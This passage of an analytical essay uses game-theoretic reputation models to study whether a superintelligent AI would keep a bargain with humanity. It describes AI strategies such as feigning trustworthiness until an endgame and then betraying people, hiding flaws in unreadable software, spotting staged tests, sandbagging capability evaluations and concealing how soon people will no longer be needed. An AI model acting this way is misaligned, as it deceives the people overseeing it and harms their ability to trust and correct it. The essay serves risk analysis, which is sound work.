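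A superintelligence would be better than any laboratory subject at working out when to stop keeping its word, so the equilibrium probably describes its behavior better than it described the borrowers'. The prediction for humans is less certain, because if they trust from habit rather than calculation, they may keep supplying well into the years when the model predicts they will stop.

### Accidents and broken promises

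In all these models, one broken promise proves that the AI is ordinary. Kreps and Wilson acknowledge that this makes reputation more powerful, because a player who can lose everything through one act will take great care to avoid that act.

Real promises sometimes fail by accident. Schmidt built a version of the lending game in which every action has a small chance of going wrong, so a lender who doesn't receive a payment can't tell whether the borrower kept the money or the cheque got lost in the post. A lender might then allow more time to a borrower who has always paid, but not to one with a bad record.

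Early in the bargain, a missed shipment of medicine should not change anyone's belief about the AI's type, because both types intend to deliver at that stage. But if humans forgave every failure, an ordinary AI could cheat and blame an accident. Humans would therefore have to withhold supplies after some failures that really were accidents, and both sides would lose some years of cooperation. Near the end, when an ordinary AI has reason to cheat, an accident would make a committed AI look ordinary, and humans would probably stop supplying it.

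### One humanity or many suppliers

Kreps and Wilson's chain store meets a different competitor in each town, and Camerer and Weigelt's borrowers met a different lender in each period. These competitors and lenders care only about their own turn. Humanity deals with the AI in every year of the bargain, so it might accept a loss now to learn something useful for later.

In the simple model, this makes no difference. Kreps and Wilson say that the equilibrium is the same if the store meets a single competitor in every town, but leave the proof to the reader. In the running example, a kept promise in the endgame raises the humans' belief only to the point where supplying next year is worth exactly as much to them as withholding. Testing the AI therefore gains them nothing in later years, so they judge each year on its own, as a one-time player would.

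It does make a difference if humans also fear an AI that cheats from the start. Suppose L = 99 and T = 500, and humans assign a probability of 1% to the committed type, 97% to the ordinary type and 2% to a type that always cheats. The probability that the AI keeps its word in the first year is then 98%, below the 99% that humans need. If a different generation made the decision each year and cared only about that year, the first would withhold, the next would have learned nothing from it, and the bargain would never begin. A single long-lived humanity would supply, because it would expect to lose about 1 in the first year and, if the AI kept its word, to gain about 40 in later years.

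A long-lived player can also have a reputation. Kreps and Wilson consider a single competitor who may be strong too, meaning that it prefers to enter even if the store is sure to fight. The two then play a game of chicken, in which the competitor keeps entering and the store keeps fighting, each losing money and hoping that the other will give in first. In a version where they can act at any moment, with a = 2 and b = one half, the sides are evenly matched when the store has a 1% chance of being strong and the competitor has a 10% chance. If the competitor's chance of being strong is only 5%, there is a 50% chance that it is weak and gives up at once.

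A dispute over the terms of the bargain could go the same way. Humans might demand a larger share and withhold cooperation until they got it, while the AI held out to show that it never gives way. Each side might accept years of losses to protect its reputation. The running example leaves out such disputes because it fixes the terms in advance.

Later results on two long-lived players mostly concern games without a known end, and are less encouraging. In 1993 the economist Klaus Schmidt (not the author of the thesis on the lending game) showed that a patient enough player can always profit from a reputation if the two players' interests conflict, in the sense that the commitment the first player would most like to make leaves the other with no more than it could secure by itself. A store's commitment to always fight meets this condition, because competitors can always stay out and get 0.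 Schmidt's guarantee does not cover the bargain, because an AI that always keeps its word gives humans 1 a year when they could secure only 0 by themselves.

The economists Martin Cripps and Jonathan Thomas later studied games in which both players want the same outcome. They found that if the players are equally patient and the committed type is unlikely, a reputation may barely help its owner. A long-lived partner may turn down a good offer that a one-time partner would take, because of what they expect to follow. The running example leaves no room for such expectations because its last year is known. What humans do in that year is settled, and what they do in each earlier year follows from it. If the end were uncertain, humans and an honest AI could get stuck without trading.

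The opposite objection is that humanity isn't a single player. Suppose a different power company supplies the AI each year, keeps the whole gain of 1, and bears only a thousandth of the loss if the AI cheats. L is then about 0.1 for the company, compared with 99 for humanity, and p* falls from 99% to 9%. If p0 is 1%, the companies keep supplying the AI until nearly the end, and the endgame lasts two years instead of 459.

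Whether this is good for humanity depends on T. In a 500-year bargain, people get 498 good years and then probably lose 99, for an expected total of about 405. If humanity decided as one player and weighed the whole loss, it would stop supplying early in the endgame and expect only about 42. In a 60-year bargain, the companies leave humanity with an expected total of about −35, while a united humanity would never start and so would lose nothing. A united humanity does better in any bargain shorter than about 95 years.

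This comparison depends on L staying at 99. If the AI could take everything people have, the loss would be larger and would offset more of the good years. A large enough loss would outweigh the gains from a bargain of any realistic length. The change would barely affect each company, because it would still bear only a thousandth of the loss.

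## What a record of kept promises can show

In a forty-year bargain with L = 1, humans might start with a 1% belief that the AI is committed, then see it keep every promise for 33 years. If the reputation models are right, humans would then have no more reason to trust it than they did in year 1, though most people would trust it more.

### Thirty-three good years

Humans start with odds of 1 to 99 that the AI is committed, a probability of 1%. By Bayes' rule, after each kept promise they multiply the odds by the probability that a committed AI would have kept it, divided by the probability that an ordinary AI would have. Until the endgame, which here begins in year 34, both types are certain to keep their promises, a pattern economists call pooling. Humans therefore multiply the odds by 1 every year, and after 33 years the odds are still 1 to 99.

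After 33 years of kept promises, the probability that the AI is committed is still 1%, and only a committed AI will keep its word in year 40. Simply counting successes would give a badly wrong forecast for that year. If each year were a toss of the same coin with an unknown bias, 33 successes in a row would make another success about 97% likely.

Promises kept during the endgame are evidence that the AI is committed, because an ordinary AI might have broken them. An ordinary AI has about a one in 99 chance of keeping all six promises from year 34 to year 39. Even after a perfect record, then, humans should put the probability that the AI is committed at only one half, which is exactly p*. With L = 9, a perfect record in a bargain long enough to begin would raise that probability to 90%, which is again exactly p*.

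A record of kept promises does rule out some partners. Suppose humans see a 1% chance that the AI is committed, a 49% chance that it is ordinary and patient, and a 50% chance that it is too hasty to wait and would cheat in the first year. One kept promise rules out the hasty type and raises the chance of a committed AI to 2%. Further kept promises leave it at 2% until the endgame. A long record is therefore better evidence of patience than of honesty, and a superintelligence could easily be patient without being honest.

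Affonso's ten-round games give a small example with real models. The two Claude Opus models cooperated in 99 to 100% of first rounds, and Gemini 3 Pro in 87%. If a player initially thought a partner was equally likely to be Claude or Gemini, seeing it cooperate in the first round would raise the probability of Claude to only about 53%, even though Claude and Gemini behaved very differently in the last round.

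### Would an AI value its word?

If the record can't raise the humans' belief before the endgame, the bargain depends on p0, the belief they start with. Kreps and Wilson could take this number as given, and the experimenters who ran the lending game could set it themselves, but nobody can do either for a superintelligence.

*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* argues that p0 should be very low. It first explains why people sometimes keep promises to someone who can do nothing more for them. A good reputation is useful, but its benefits come much later, and natural selection had difficulty finding genes that make people keep their word only when their reputation is at stake. It was easier for evolution to give them a general dislike of lying and cheating. An AI that can work out when its reputation matters doesn't need that general dislike, so it would probably be the ordinary type.

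According to the chapter, human honour is also unreliable when one side is much stronger. In the eighteenth century the East India Company backed Mir Jafar, a commander of Bengal's forces, in his bid to rule Bengal, but not long afterward the Company effectively ruled it. The footnotes give counterexamples, including rulers who generously rewarded foreign supporters, and European powers that mostly kept their treaties with Native Americans.

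Developers could try to train an AI to keep deals. According to the chapter, this would probably produce, at best, something that resembles promise-keeping only as much as a taste for ice cream resembles the drive to have children. Evolution gave people a liking for sugar and fat because calories helped them survive and reproduce, and people later invented desserts to satisfy that liking. An AI with a similarly distorted taste for kept promises might, for example, make billions of trivial agreements with copies of itself.

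This is a better argument against honour that arises by accident than against honour that developers instil. Evolution had no honourable creatures to copy, but language models learn from a great deal of human writing in which people keep promises and resent those who break them. Developers then train the models further to behave well. The chapter accepts that weaker AIs may keep deals for this reason. Affonso's results also suggest that training can produce something like commitment. These are weak grounds for a high p0, but they make a p0 of zero hard to defend.

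How much the dispute matters depends on L. If L = 1, one person who puts p0 at 1% and another who puts it at 0.1% can still agree on a forty-year bargain. If L = 99, neither estimate is high enough to start one.

### A promise made by a younger system

Even an honourable AI may not stay honourable. The chapter describes the good behaviour of current systems as a mask that still largely controls what they do, and predicts that the mask will fail as they become superintelligent. It compares the AI's early promises to those people make at age four, which few feel obliged to keep as adults. An adult who breaks such a promise isn't being dishonest, because they now judge whether it counts with much more understanding than they had when they made it.

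Suppose humans know for certain that today's system is committed, but its developer retrains it every year, and each retraining has a 95% chance of preserving the commitment. After twenty years, the chance that it is still committed is about 36%, too low for humans to supply in a last year with L = 1. With L = 9 they would need a 90% chance, so each retraining would need about a 99.5% chance of preserving the commitment.

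The record would not help them notice the change. If the system became ordinary in year 12, it would still keep its promises for the same reason as any other ordinary AI, and nobody would learn of the change until the endgame.

Retraining could also make an ordinary system committed. If it did so 5% of the time, the chance of having a committed system after twenty years would be 56% instead of 36%. Developers' ability to do this depends on how well they understand what their training produces, and according to the chapter, they understand it poorly.

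### Telling keepers from breakers

*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* considers an AI company negotiating with its own young AI while a reckless competitor is two months away from building a superintelligence that would destroy both humanity and the young AI. The company and its AI would both be better off if the company let the AI grow first and the AI kept its word. But even if the AI could bind its future self, humans would have no way to check that it had.

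The chapter compares them to someone buying a used car. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the price is $8,000. The buyer gains $2,000 if the car works and loses $8,000 if it doesn't. In the running example's terms, L = 4, so the buyer should be at least 80% sure that the car works before buying it. The salesman's promises don't help, because a dishonest salesman would make them too.

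The comparison also suggests a type of AI that the reputation models leave out. Some salesmen are honest with mechanics and cheat everyone else. Likewise, an AI might keep its deals only with partners who can tell whether it will, because only they would refuse to deal with an AI that was going to cheat them. If humans could reliably predict what a young AI would do as a superintelligence, and released it only if it would keep its word, then even an AI that cared nothing for honour would have a reason to become honourable.

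Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, showed in 2014 that this can happen between computer programs. Their programs played a prisoner's dilemma once, and each could read the other's code. A program called FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. The researchers proved that two FairBots cooperate even though each one's choice depends on the other's, and even if their code is written differently.

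The proof uses a result in logic called Löb's theorem. If there were a proof that both programs cooperate, each would find it and cooperate, so the statement that both cooperate would be true. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement itself. So there is a proof that both programs cooperate, and both find it and cooperate.

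Such programs don't need a later round to keep them honest, so they can cooperate even when the last day is known. If humans could read an AI in this way, they could supply it in year T. But the chapter argues they can't, because they would have to analyse the decisions of the superintelligence that the young AI will become, which is much harder than finding out what the young AI now believes. They also couldn't trust the AI's help. An AI that isn't very intelligent may be wrong about its own future, and a very intelligent one can probably give them tools that produce the answer it wants. Another program from the same research, PrudentBot, cooperates with partners that provably cooperate with it but betrays certain "suckers", and humans who supply an AI they can't read may be in the same position as those suckers.

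However, the bargain requires only enough confidence, not proof. Suppose humans develop a test of the AI's inner workings that catches nine out of ten ordinary AIs and never misidentifies a committed one. Passing the test multiplies the odds that an AI is committed by ten, which raises the humans' belief that it is committed from 1% to about 9%. This shortens the endgame from seven years to four with L = 1, and from 44 years to 23 with L = 9. Thirty-three years of kept promises could not achieve this, but even a modest test can, provided that an ordinary AI can't learn to pass it.

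A test of behavior is harder to design. An ordinary AI keeps its word whenever it has future gains to protect, so a test is informative only if the AI thinks the last day has come. Humans could stage such a day. Suppose the rest of the bargain is worth 20 to the AI and it would gain 1 by cheating today. It will cheat only if it thinks the chance that the day is staged is below 5%. Some frontier models already suspect that they are being tested, and an ordinary AI that suspected a test would pass it.

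Staging a last day may also mean lying to the AI. The chapter opposes breaking promises to language models, even for research. It mentions that in mid-2024 ChatGPT sometimes gave more thorough answers when users promised it $2,000, which some never intended to pay.

### When cheating is hard to see

The argument so far has assumed that humans notice every broken promise. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) is about what happens to a reputation when actions can't be seen directly. In its model, a long-lived player meets an endless series of partners, each of whom plays once. The long-lived player is either committed to one way of acting or "normal", meaning that she does whatever is best for her. Her partners see only a signal of what she does, such as whether a product works, and any signal can follow any action. But if she always acts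 the same way, they could work out what she is doing from how often each signal appears, given enough signals.

Cripps and colleagues prove that a normal player can't keep a false reputation for commitment forever if she would not choose the committed behavior in a single exchange and her partners have only one best response to it. In every equilibrium, her partners eventually learn that she is normal.

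Suppose that the AI trades batches of medicine for supplies. A batch works 95% of the time if the AI makes it honestly and 75% of the time if it cuts corners. If humans were sure that even an ordinary AI was making every batch honestly, they would learn nothing about its type from a bad batch, because both types would produce bad batches equally often. If they act only on their belief about its type, they would go on supplying it as before. The ordinary AI would then lose nothing by cutting corners, so it would cut them. In equilibrium it must therefore cut corners at least some of the time, which makes its batches fail slightly more often than a committed AI's. Over enough batches, humans learn its type from this difference. The theorem also covers cases in which humans base their response on more than their belief.

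An AI's reputation for keeping promises can last in a game without a known end if humans see every breach, because the first breach ends the bargain. The AI risks less by cheating if humans see only indirect signs of its conduct, since one bad result doesn't prove that it cheated.

A reputation can still take a long time to fade. If the ordinary AI cuts corners on a quarter of its batches, 90% of all its batches work instead of 95%. Humans who begin 90% sure that it is committed would need about 210 batches, on average, before their belief falls to 10%. That takes seven months if a batch arrives every day and two centuries if one arrives every year. Cripps and colleagues also note an earlier result by the economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine that a patient enough player can expect to earn nearly as much as if others knew she was committed. She makes these gains early, while her reputation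 lasts.

Imperfect observation therefore makes the record more informative to humans but the AI's conduct worse for them. Humans can learn from many small exchanges whose results they can count. But if the AI can cheat without changing those results, for example by hiding a flaw in software that people can't read, the theorem's condition about frequencies fails. The record will then look perfect no matter how long it gets, and the AI will have no reason to avoid cheating.

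Cripps and colleagues conclude that reputations can last only if something keeps renewing doubt about a player's type, such as a chance that the type changes over time. Retraining could renew that doubt about an AI. In the supplement's argument, the possibility that a system will change is a reason not to rely on its promises. But that possibility also means that humans who catch one system cheating can't be certain that its successor is ordinary, so the successor has a reputation to protect.

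### Starting small

People often risk little at first with an unfamiliar partner. Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2016), in *Starting Small*, give the example of a professor who moves to a new city and has a new dentist do a minor procedure before any major work. Watson (1999), in *Starting small and renegotiation*, models a partnership in which neither side knows whether the other would betray it, and the two jointly decide how much is at stake over time. He studies an equilibrium in which the stakes start small and rise as the partners learn about each other. The two types, those who would betray and those who would not, separate more quickly when both sides are uncertain than when only one is. In the running example, only the humans are uncertain.

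Whether rising stakes expose an ordinary AI depends on its patience. Suppose every payoff in the running example grows by a factor g each year, and the AI values a unit next year at d units today. It gets B if it cheats now, and 1 + g × d × B if it waits a year and then cheats. Cheating now is better if g × d is less than (B − 1) / B, and the same condition applies if it could wait longer. Because the stakes are rising, g is above 1, so an ordinary AI will reveal itself at the start only if it discounts the future by more than 1/B a year, which is 50% when B = 2 and 1% when B = 100.

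An AI that gains a great deal by cheating and is slightly impatient is therefore the easiest to expose. Suppose B = 100, L = 99, p0 = 1% and the AI discounts the future by 5% a year. If the bargain starts at full size, an ordinary AI cheats in the first year. The expected loss to humans is 98, so the bargain is worth trying only if it could last about 9,800 years. If humans start at 1% of full size and raise the stakes by 4% a year, an ordinary AI still cheats in the first year, but the expected loss is only about 1, and the bargain is worth trying if it could last about 190 years.

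This plan is hard to stick to. If the AI keeps its word in the first year, humans know that it is committed and have no reason to spend more than a century working up to full trade. But an ordinary AI that expects them to move straight to full trade will keep its first promise and cheat in the second year. Watson addresses this kind of temptation by letting partners agree to change their plans along the way. He shows that a strong condition on such renegotiation singles out the equilibrium that starts small.

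The experiments in *Starting Small* show a similar conflict between encouraging cooperation and learning about a partner. Pairs of people played a prisoner's dilemma twice, with the stakes split between the rounds. They earned most when about a third of the stakes were in the first round. When players proposed the split themselves, they moved toward this one and cooperated more under it than when a computer imposed it. Andreoni and colleagues explain that moving stakes to the second round encourages untrustworthy players to cooperate in the first, which makes their cooperation a worse guide to what they will do next. If too much is left for the second round, the first becomes cheap talk, meaning that players lose nothing by looking honest.

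In a two-year version of the running example, an ordinary AI that expects a kept promise to win it further supplies will cheat in the first year only if more than two-thirds of the stakes fall in that year. The division that worked best for people would give it a strong reason to wait until the second year to cheat. The division it proposed would not reveal much either, since it could propose whatever an honest AI would.

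An AI that doubts it has a future is less likely to wait to cheat. If there were a 60% chance each year that its developer would replace it with a system whose goals were unrelated to its own, then with B = 2 it would cheat early even if the stakes rose by 20% a year. But what humans learned from an AI that didn't cheat would soon be out of date, because its developer would probably replace it within a year. If its successors were likely to share its goals, it could wait and let them cheat.

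If a superintelligence expects to be able to seize everything later, however little people hand over now, it can accept small exchanges as a means of reaching that point. If it cares about the distant future, it may discount future gains by much less than 1% a year, and would then keep its promises as the stakes rose.

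## Uncertainty about the end date

In the reputation models, both sides know which year is the last, and humans are unsure only about the AI's type. But nobody knows today in which year machines will do all human work more cheaply than people, and backward induction has to start from a last year that both sides know. Whether this uncertainty saves the bargain depends on who is uncertain, and on whether everybody knows a date by which the end must have come. To separate this uncertainty from uncertainty about the AI's type, suppose everybody knows that the AI is ordinary.

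### When neither side knows the date

The hazard, h, is the probability that the current year is the last, given that the end has not yet come. Suppose h is the same every year and neither side can tell that a year was the last until it is over. As in the bargain without an end, humans permanently stop supplying once the AI cheats.

With a constant hazard h, the bargain lasts 1/h years on average, so a hazard of 10% means ten years. Keeping the bargain is therefore worth 1/h to the AI. Cheating is worth B, so the AI keeps the bargain if h is at most 1/B. The hazard can be as high as 50% if B = 2, but no more than 0.1% if B = 1,000, because the AI would then have to expect a thousand more years of trade to forgo cheating.

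Impatience has the same effect as a higher hazard. If the AI values a unit next year at d units today, it will keep the bargain only if (1 − h) × d meets the threshold that d alone had to meet in the reputation models. That threshold was 99% for B = 100, so an AI that discounts the future by 1% a year will cheat if there is any hazard.

Under these conditions humans do well even in year T, the last year of trade, because the AI doesn't know it is the last and keeps its word. The next year, the AI finds that it needs nothing more from people, and nothing in the arrangement stops it from taking their land.

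### A latest possible date

Suppose both sides know T can't be later than year 40, although it may well come sooner. If year 40 arrives, both sides know it is the last year, and humans withhold in it. In year 39, either that year is the last or humans will withhold in the next one, so the AI has nothing to lose by cheating, and the bargain unravels as before.

The odds of reaching year 40 make no difference. With a hazard of 20% in each earlier year, the bargain has about one chance in 6,000 of lasting that long. An AI with B = 2 would cooperate if the hazard stayed at 20% forever, but with the limit in place it never gets the chance to.

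The Sun will not last forever, so any trade on Earth has a latest possible date, and taken literally this result would rule out nearly all cooperation. That distant limit doesn't lead people to cheat each other today, because an induction that starts billions of years away requires billions of layers of knowledge about what the other side knows, and no one has that. The result matters for the bargain if the limit is close and public, for example if everybody accepted that people will have nothing left to sell after 2080.

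### When only the AI knows the date

Suppose next that the AI knows T exactly, while humans know only the hazard. The AI would probably have the better estimate anyway. In any year before T, it can either cheat and get B, or keep its word, get 1, and still collect B later. If it is patient enough, it keeps its word until year T and then cheats, however large or small B is.

Each year, then, humans gain 1 with probability 1 − h and lose L with probability h. They do better to supply as long as h is at most 1/(1 + L):

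| L | Highest hazard at which humans supply | Average length of the bargain at that hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 years |
| 9 | 10% | 10 years |
| 99 | 1% | 100 years |

This is the same threshold as the critical belief p*, with 1 − h as the chance of fair treatment in a given year. It means people must expect at least L good years before the bad one. With L = 99 and a hazard of 0.5%, they can expect 199 good years followed by a loss of 99, for an average net gain of 100. There is still a 39% chance that T comes within the first 99 years and leaves them worse off than if they had never supplied anything.

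An AI that knows the end date is in one way the safer partner. With B = 1,000 and a hazard of 0.5%, it keeps its word until T, while an AI that doesn't know the date cheats immediately. Humans' uncertainty about the date can therefore sustain cooperation until the last year, but the AI is then certain to betray them. If humans are also unsure of the AI's type, there is at least a chance that it is the committed type and will keep its word. If they put that chance at one half, they could accept twice the hazard, or 2% with L = 99.

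A constant hazard is a special case. Suppose L = 9 and everybody expects a hazard of 5% for twenty years and 15% after that. Humans will withhold from year 21, because 15% is above their limit of 10%. The AI can work this out, so in year 20 it has no future trade to protect and cheats whether or not T has come. Humans foresee that and withhold in year 20 too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, so the bargain fails from the start. The hazard rises in this way whenever people broadly agree on when the end is most likely. If most forecasts put T around 2050 and hardly any put it after 2070, then if T had not come by 2068, there would be a high chance of it coming that year.

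### Knowing the date almost exactly

Cooperation unravels from a foreseeable limit, or a foreseeable rise in the hazard, only if both sides foresee it and each knows that the other does. Economists showed in the 1980s that players can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma of finite length if each has private information about the number of rounds, so cooperation doesn't require them to be completely ignorant of when the game will end.

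Neyman (1999), in *Cooperation in Repeated Games*, proved that an extremely small gap in common knowledge of a game's length can be enough to sustain cooperation. For any outcome of a one-off game that gives each player at least what they could secure alone, some finitely repeated version with the right small doubt about its length has a subgame-perfect equilibrium as close as one likes to that outcome. The doubt is small in three ways. The players always know the length T to within some fixed number of rounds. With probability 1 − ε they know it exactly, and this knowledge is mutual to order εT, meaning that each knows that the other knows, and so on for εT steps. The amount by which T departs from its expected value is exponentially small. In an earlier version, *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, the players know T to within a single round.

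For a bargain of 1,000 years and an ε of 1%, the players' knowledge would be mutual to order ten, meaning that everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on for ten levels. The induction needs a chain of 1,999 links to get from year 1,000 back to year 1, though even ten levels are more than most people could follow.

Two parties can know the end date T to within a year and still trade, as in the following example. Suppose humans learn which pair of years T falls in, out of 9–10, 11–12, 13–14 and so on without end, while the AI learns which pair it falls in out of 10–11, 12–13 and so on. Let the hazard be 10%, which makes the later year of any pair 47% likely, and set L = 0.5 and B = 1.5.

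If T is 10, the AI knows only that T is 10 or 11. In year 10 it can cheat and get 1.5, or keep its word and get 1 plus a 47% chance of 1.5 in year 11. Keeping its word is worth 1.71 on average, so it does that. Humans know that T is 9 or 10, so in year 10 they know that the year is the last. They still supply because the AI doesn't know this and will keep its word.

If T is 11, the AI has ruled out year 10 by the time year 11 arrives, so it recognises the end and cheats. Humans know only that T is 11 or 12. They have a 47% chance of gaining 1 and a 53% chance of losing 0.5, so they gain 0.21 on average by supplying.

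Each side is willing to keep trading because the other is unsure when trade will end, but this works only if the pairs of possible end dates have no upper limit. If T could not be later than year 40, whoever held the last pair would stop, the holder of the pair below would foresee this and stop too, and trade would collapse one pair at a time.

Higher stakes require more uncertainty about the end date. With L = 99, humans would not supply even at a 2% risk, so they would have to stop long before an end date that they knew to within a year. This is consistent with Neyman's theorem, which concerns results over the whole of a long game, which a few lost rounds at the end hardly change. The theorem establishes only that a cooperative equilibrium exists, and never trading is also an equilibrium.

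Salmi (2024), in *Private Information about the Game Horizon*, describes a more familiar kind of doubt. Two partners each know privately when they will leave, and the partnership ends when the first one leaves. In each period, each partner can work or shirk. Working lowers their own payoff but raises the other's by more. If it lowers their own by 1 and raises the other's by 2, the payoffs match the running example with L = 1 and B = 2, except that both sides can cheat.

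If the two partners' leaving dates are independent, each works until their own last period and only then shirks. Salmi explains why neither shirks a period earlier. A partner whose last period is the next one thinks the other probably expects to stay longer, and will therefore still work in that period if nobody has shirked yet. The leaving partner works now to keep the other working. With these payoffs, the equilibrium holds as long as each partner's chance of leaving is no more than about 29% per period.

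Cooperation is harder to sustain when the partners probably have the same end date, for instance because their firm is closing. Let α be the probability that the dates coincide. With the same payoffs, the simple strategy fails once α reaches one third, however long the partnership is likely to last. Salmi proves that cooperation is still possible for any α below 1. The partners cooperate fully until some number of periods before their dates and then start to shirk at random, so each further period in which one partner works makes it more likely that this partner's date is the later one. If the partnership is expected to last long enough, they get nearly the whole gain from working together. The logic resembles that of the reputation models, except that no partner is honest by nature and each is uncertain only about what the other knows.

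### When humans learn the date too

In another version of Salmi's model, the game ends when one partner leaves. That partner knows the date, and the other may have learned it. This resembles the position of a superintelligence and a humanity that may or may not have worked out T. Salmi points out that the partner who knows the date for certain has no reputation to build. The other partner does have one to build, because it benefits from seeming uninformed.

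In the running example, suppose the AI gives a probability u to humans not knowing the date. In year T only humans who don't know the date will supply. In the year before, the AI therefore keeps its word if u is at least (B − 1)/B, which is one half when B = 2. If u is smaller, humans who know the date supply only some of the time in the final years, and whenever they do, the AI becomes more confident that they don't know. The calculation runs as it did for the AI's type, with the roles exchanged and the AI's gain from cheating in place of humans' loss. An AI with B = 2 that puts u at only 1% is sure to keep its word until seven years remain. With B = 100 it may start to cheat when 459 years remain. (The hazard must be low enough that humans who don't know the date are willing to supply.)

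Learning the date therefore helps people mainly if they can keep it secret. Suppose T = 40. If humans know this and the AI is sure that they don't, humans can supply for 39 years, withhold in the fortieth and end with 39. If a government announces the date, humans end with nothing. Salmi draws a similar conclusion for employers, who may preserve more cooperation by telling workers privately about a coming closure than by announcing it.

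Salmi suspects that the result fails if the players learn each other's dates over time, since they would then have to begin shirking earlier and earlier. That is a serious limit here, because humans and a superintelligence would watch each other for decades. Both sides would learn something about T from each new automated factory, and each would know that the other had seen it.

### Experiments with an uncertain end

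Experimenters can't run an endless game, so they let a random draw decide after each round whether there will be another. Under this rule, people behave less opportunistically when further rounds are more likely, much as the theory predicts.

It is less clear whether an uncertain end produces more cooperation than a known one. *The impact of the termination rule on cooperation* (Normann and Wallace, 2012) compared a known last round, an unknown one, and random endings with high and low chances of continuing. Average cooperation did not differ significantly between them, although the rule could affect how cooperation changed over time and what happened near the end. This fits the finding that people can cooperate for many rounds even when they know which round is the last.

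Bruttel, Güth and Kamecke (2012), in *Finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments without a commonly known end*, came closest to testing the theory of almost-common knowledge. They gave one partner the correct number of rounds and the other a number five too low. Both players knew that the game was finite, but its length was not common knowledge. Many people kept cooperating beyond the number of rounds they had been given.

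In another experiment, Bruttel and her co-authors let people choose not to learn how long the game would be. Pairs who didn't know the length avoided the usual drop in cooperation at the end, but their cooperation fell faster in the middle, especially if players didn't know that their partner had also preferred not to find out. If the AI chose not to find out when it would stop needing people, it would apparently have to convince them that it didn't know.

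People also try to guess when a match will end. If the chance of ending is the same after every round, the expected number of remaining rounds never changes, so cooperation should not fall as the match goes on. In one experiment it did fall, and the researchers suspected "sniping", which means defecting in the round one guesses will be the last. Such guesses help little in a laboratory, where the end is truly random, but an AI that could estimate T better than chance would benefit from them.

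*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports prisoner's dilemma tournaments among 24 players. The main tournaments began with two copies each of ten fixed programs and two language models, and the most successful players gained copies after each of the first four phases. The models' prompt included the probability that the match would end after each round. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating with a partner who never forgives a defection is worthwhile only if that probability is at most 50%.

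| Chance that the match ends after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperates | GPT-4o mini cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Gemini behaved as the theory recommends, and in the harshest tournament it grew from 2 of the 24 places to 16, while GPT-4o mini died out. Payne and Alloui-Cros read this as strategic adaptation by one model and rigidity in the other. But they ran each tournament only once, and at 75%, three in four matches ended after one round, so the last row mostly shows how the models opened a match. GPT-4o mini may have cooperated more there because its partners had less time to defect against it.

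Programs that learn by trial and error also cooperate less when the game is more likely to end. In Liu's experiments, they cooperated about 4% of the time when each round had a 50% chance of being the last, and about 32% of the time when the chance was 10%.

An uncertain end date can keep an AI honest only if the AI looks ahead, which a superintelligence presumably would. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, argues that agents that predict the other player's next move and choose the best reply should generally fail to sustain cooperation that depends on later rounds, while agents that compare whole plans for the future should succeed. Simulations with Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, supported this.

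In all these experiments, though, a random number generator or the experimenter ended the match, so players could not change the end date or find it out in advance on their own.

### What humans can know about the date

Forecasts made in 2026 differ by decades. In July, the median forecast on the website Metaculus for the first general AI system was October 2032. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reports that its expert panel gave an 80% chance of artificial general intelligence before 2100 and, assuming it arrives by then, a median date of 2050. The panel's forecast was for AI that outdoes nearly all professionals in jobs that are mainly not physical, so people might still be repairing power lines for the AI some time afterward.

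If T did follow those dates, a median six years away would mean a hazard of about 11% a year, and humans should supply only if L is at most about 8. The expert panel's figures imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050, or a hazard of about 2% a year, which would justify supplying with L up to about 46. People who think they would lose 99 years' worth of trade if the bargain broke should refuse on either forecast.

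The AI has good reason not to help humans narrow the range of possible end dates. Mohseni analyses a similar problem, in which humans test an AI's capability before deciding whether to halt its development. In this analysis, an AI may be weak or highly capable, and its capability is unrelated to whether it shares human goals. A capable AI can sandbag, meaning make itself look weak, but doing so leaves it worse off, and the test detects it with some probability.

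Suppose that humans gain 1 by letting a weak AI continue, gain 5 from a capable AI that shares their goals, and lose 15 from a capable AI that doesn't. If half of capable AIs are of each kind, humans lose 5 on average by letting one continue, so they would halt any AI they knew was capable. Suppose also that an AI gains 10 if humans let it continue, that it loses 1 by hiding its capability, and that the test catches one hider in five. A capable AI then gets nothing if it is honest and 7 on average if it hides, so every capable AI hides. If one AI in ten is capable, humans do best by letting the AIs that look weak continue, which gives them 0.5 on average. They would get 0.9 if capable AIs were honest.

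The AIs that share human goals hide too, because humans would halt them along with the others. Catching an AI hiding is therefore no evidence about its goals. Mohseni's result holds when capable AIs are not too common, here no more than one in five. If there were more, humans would not trust a weak-looking AI enough to continue. Even if much better tests caught 80% of hiders, an AI would still gain 1 on average by hiding.

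The same reasoning applies to T. Humans who learn that the end is near will withhold cooperation, so the AI gains by making it look distant. This is true even of an AI that would keep its word in year T, since it would lose good years of trade if people panicked. Mohseni advises against basing a decision to halt on capability alone, because this gives every capable AI a reason to hide what it can do. He recommends also watching how much of the labour, chips and power that AI systems need still comes from people. An AI can easily answer test questions badly, but a chain of automated chip factories would be much harder to hide.

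People's suspicions can also lead the AI to betray them earlier. An AI that knows T will wait until then only if it expects humans to keep supplying. With B = 1,000, it needs to be 99.9% sure that they will supply next year. If it sees even a 0.2% chance that an inspector will notice the new factories and people will stop supplying, it does better to break the bargain now. With a larger prize, a smaller risk of discovery is enough to end an otherwise stable bargain.

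### An end that the AI can bring closer

The AI can choose to build replacements for human work, and T depends largely on how fast it does so. The analysis so far has treated the hazard as outside both sides' control.

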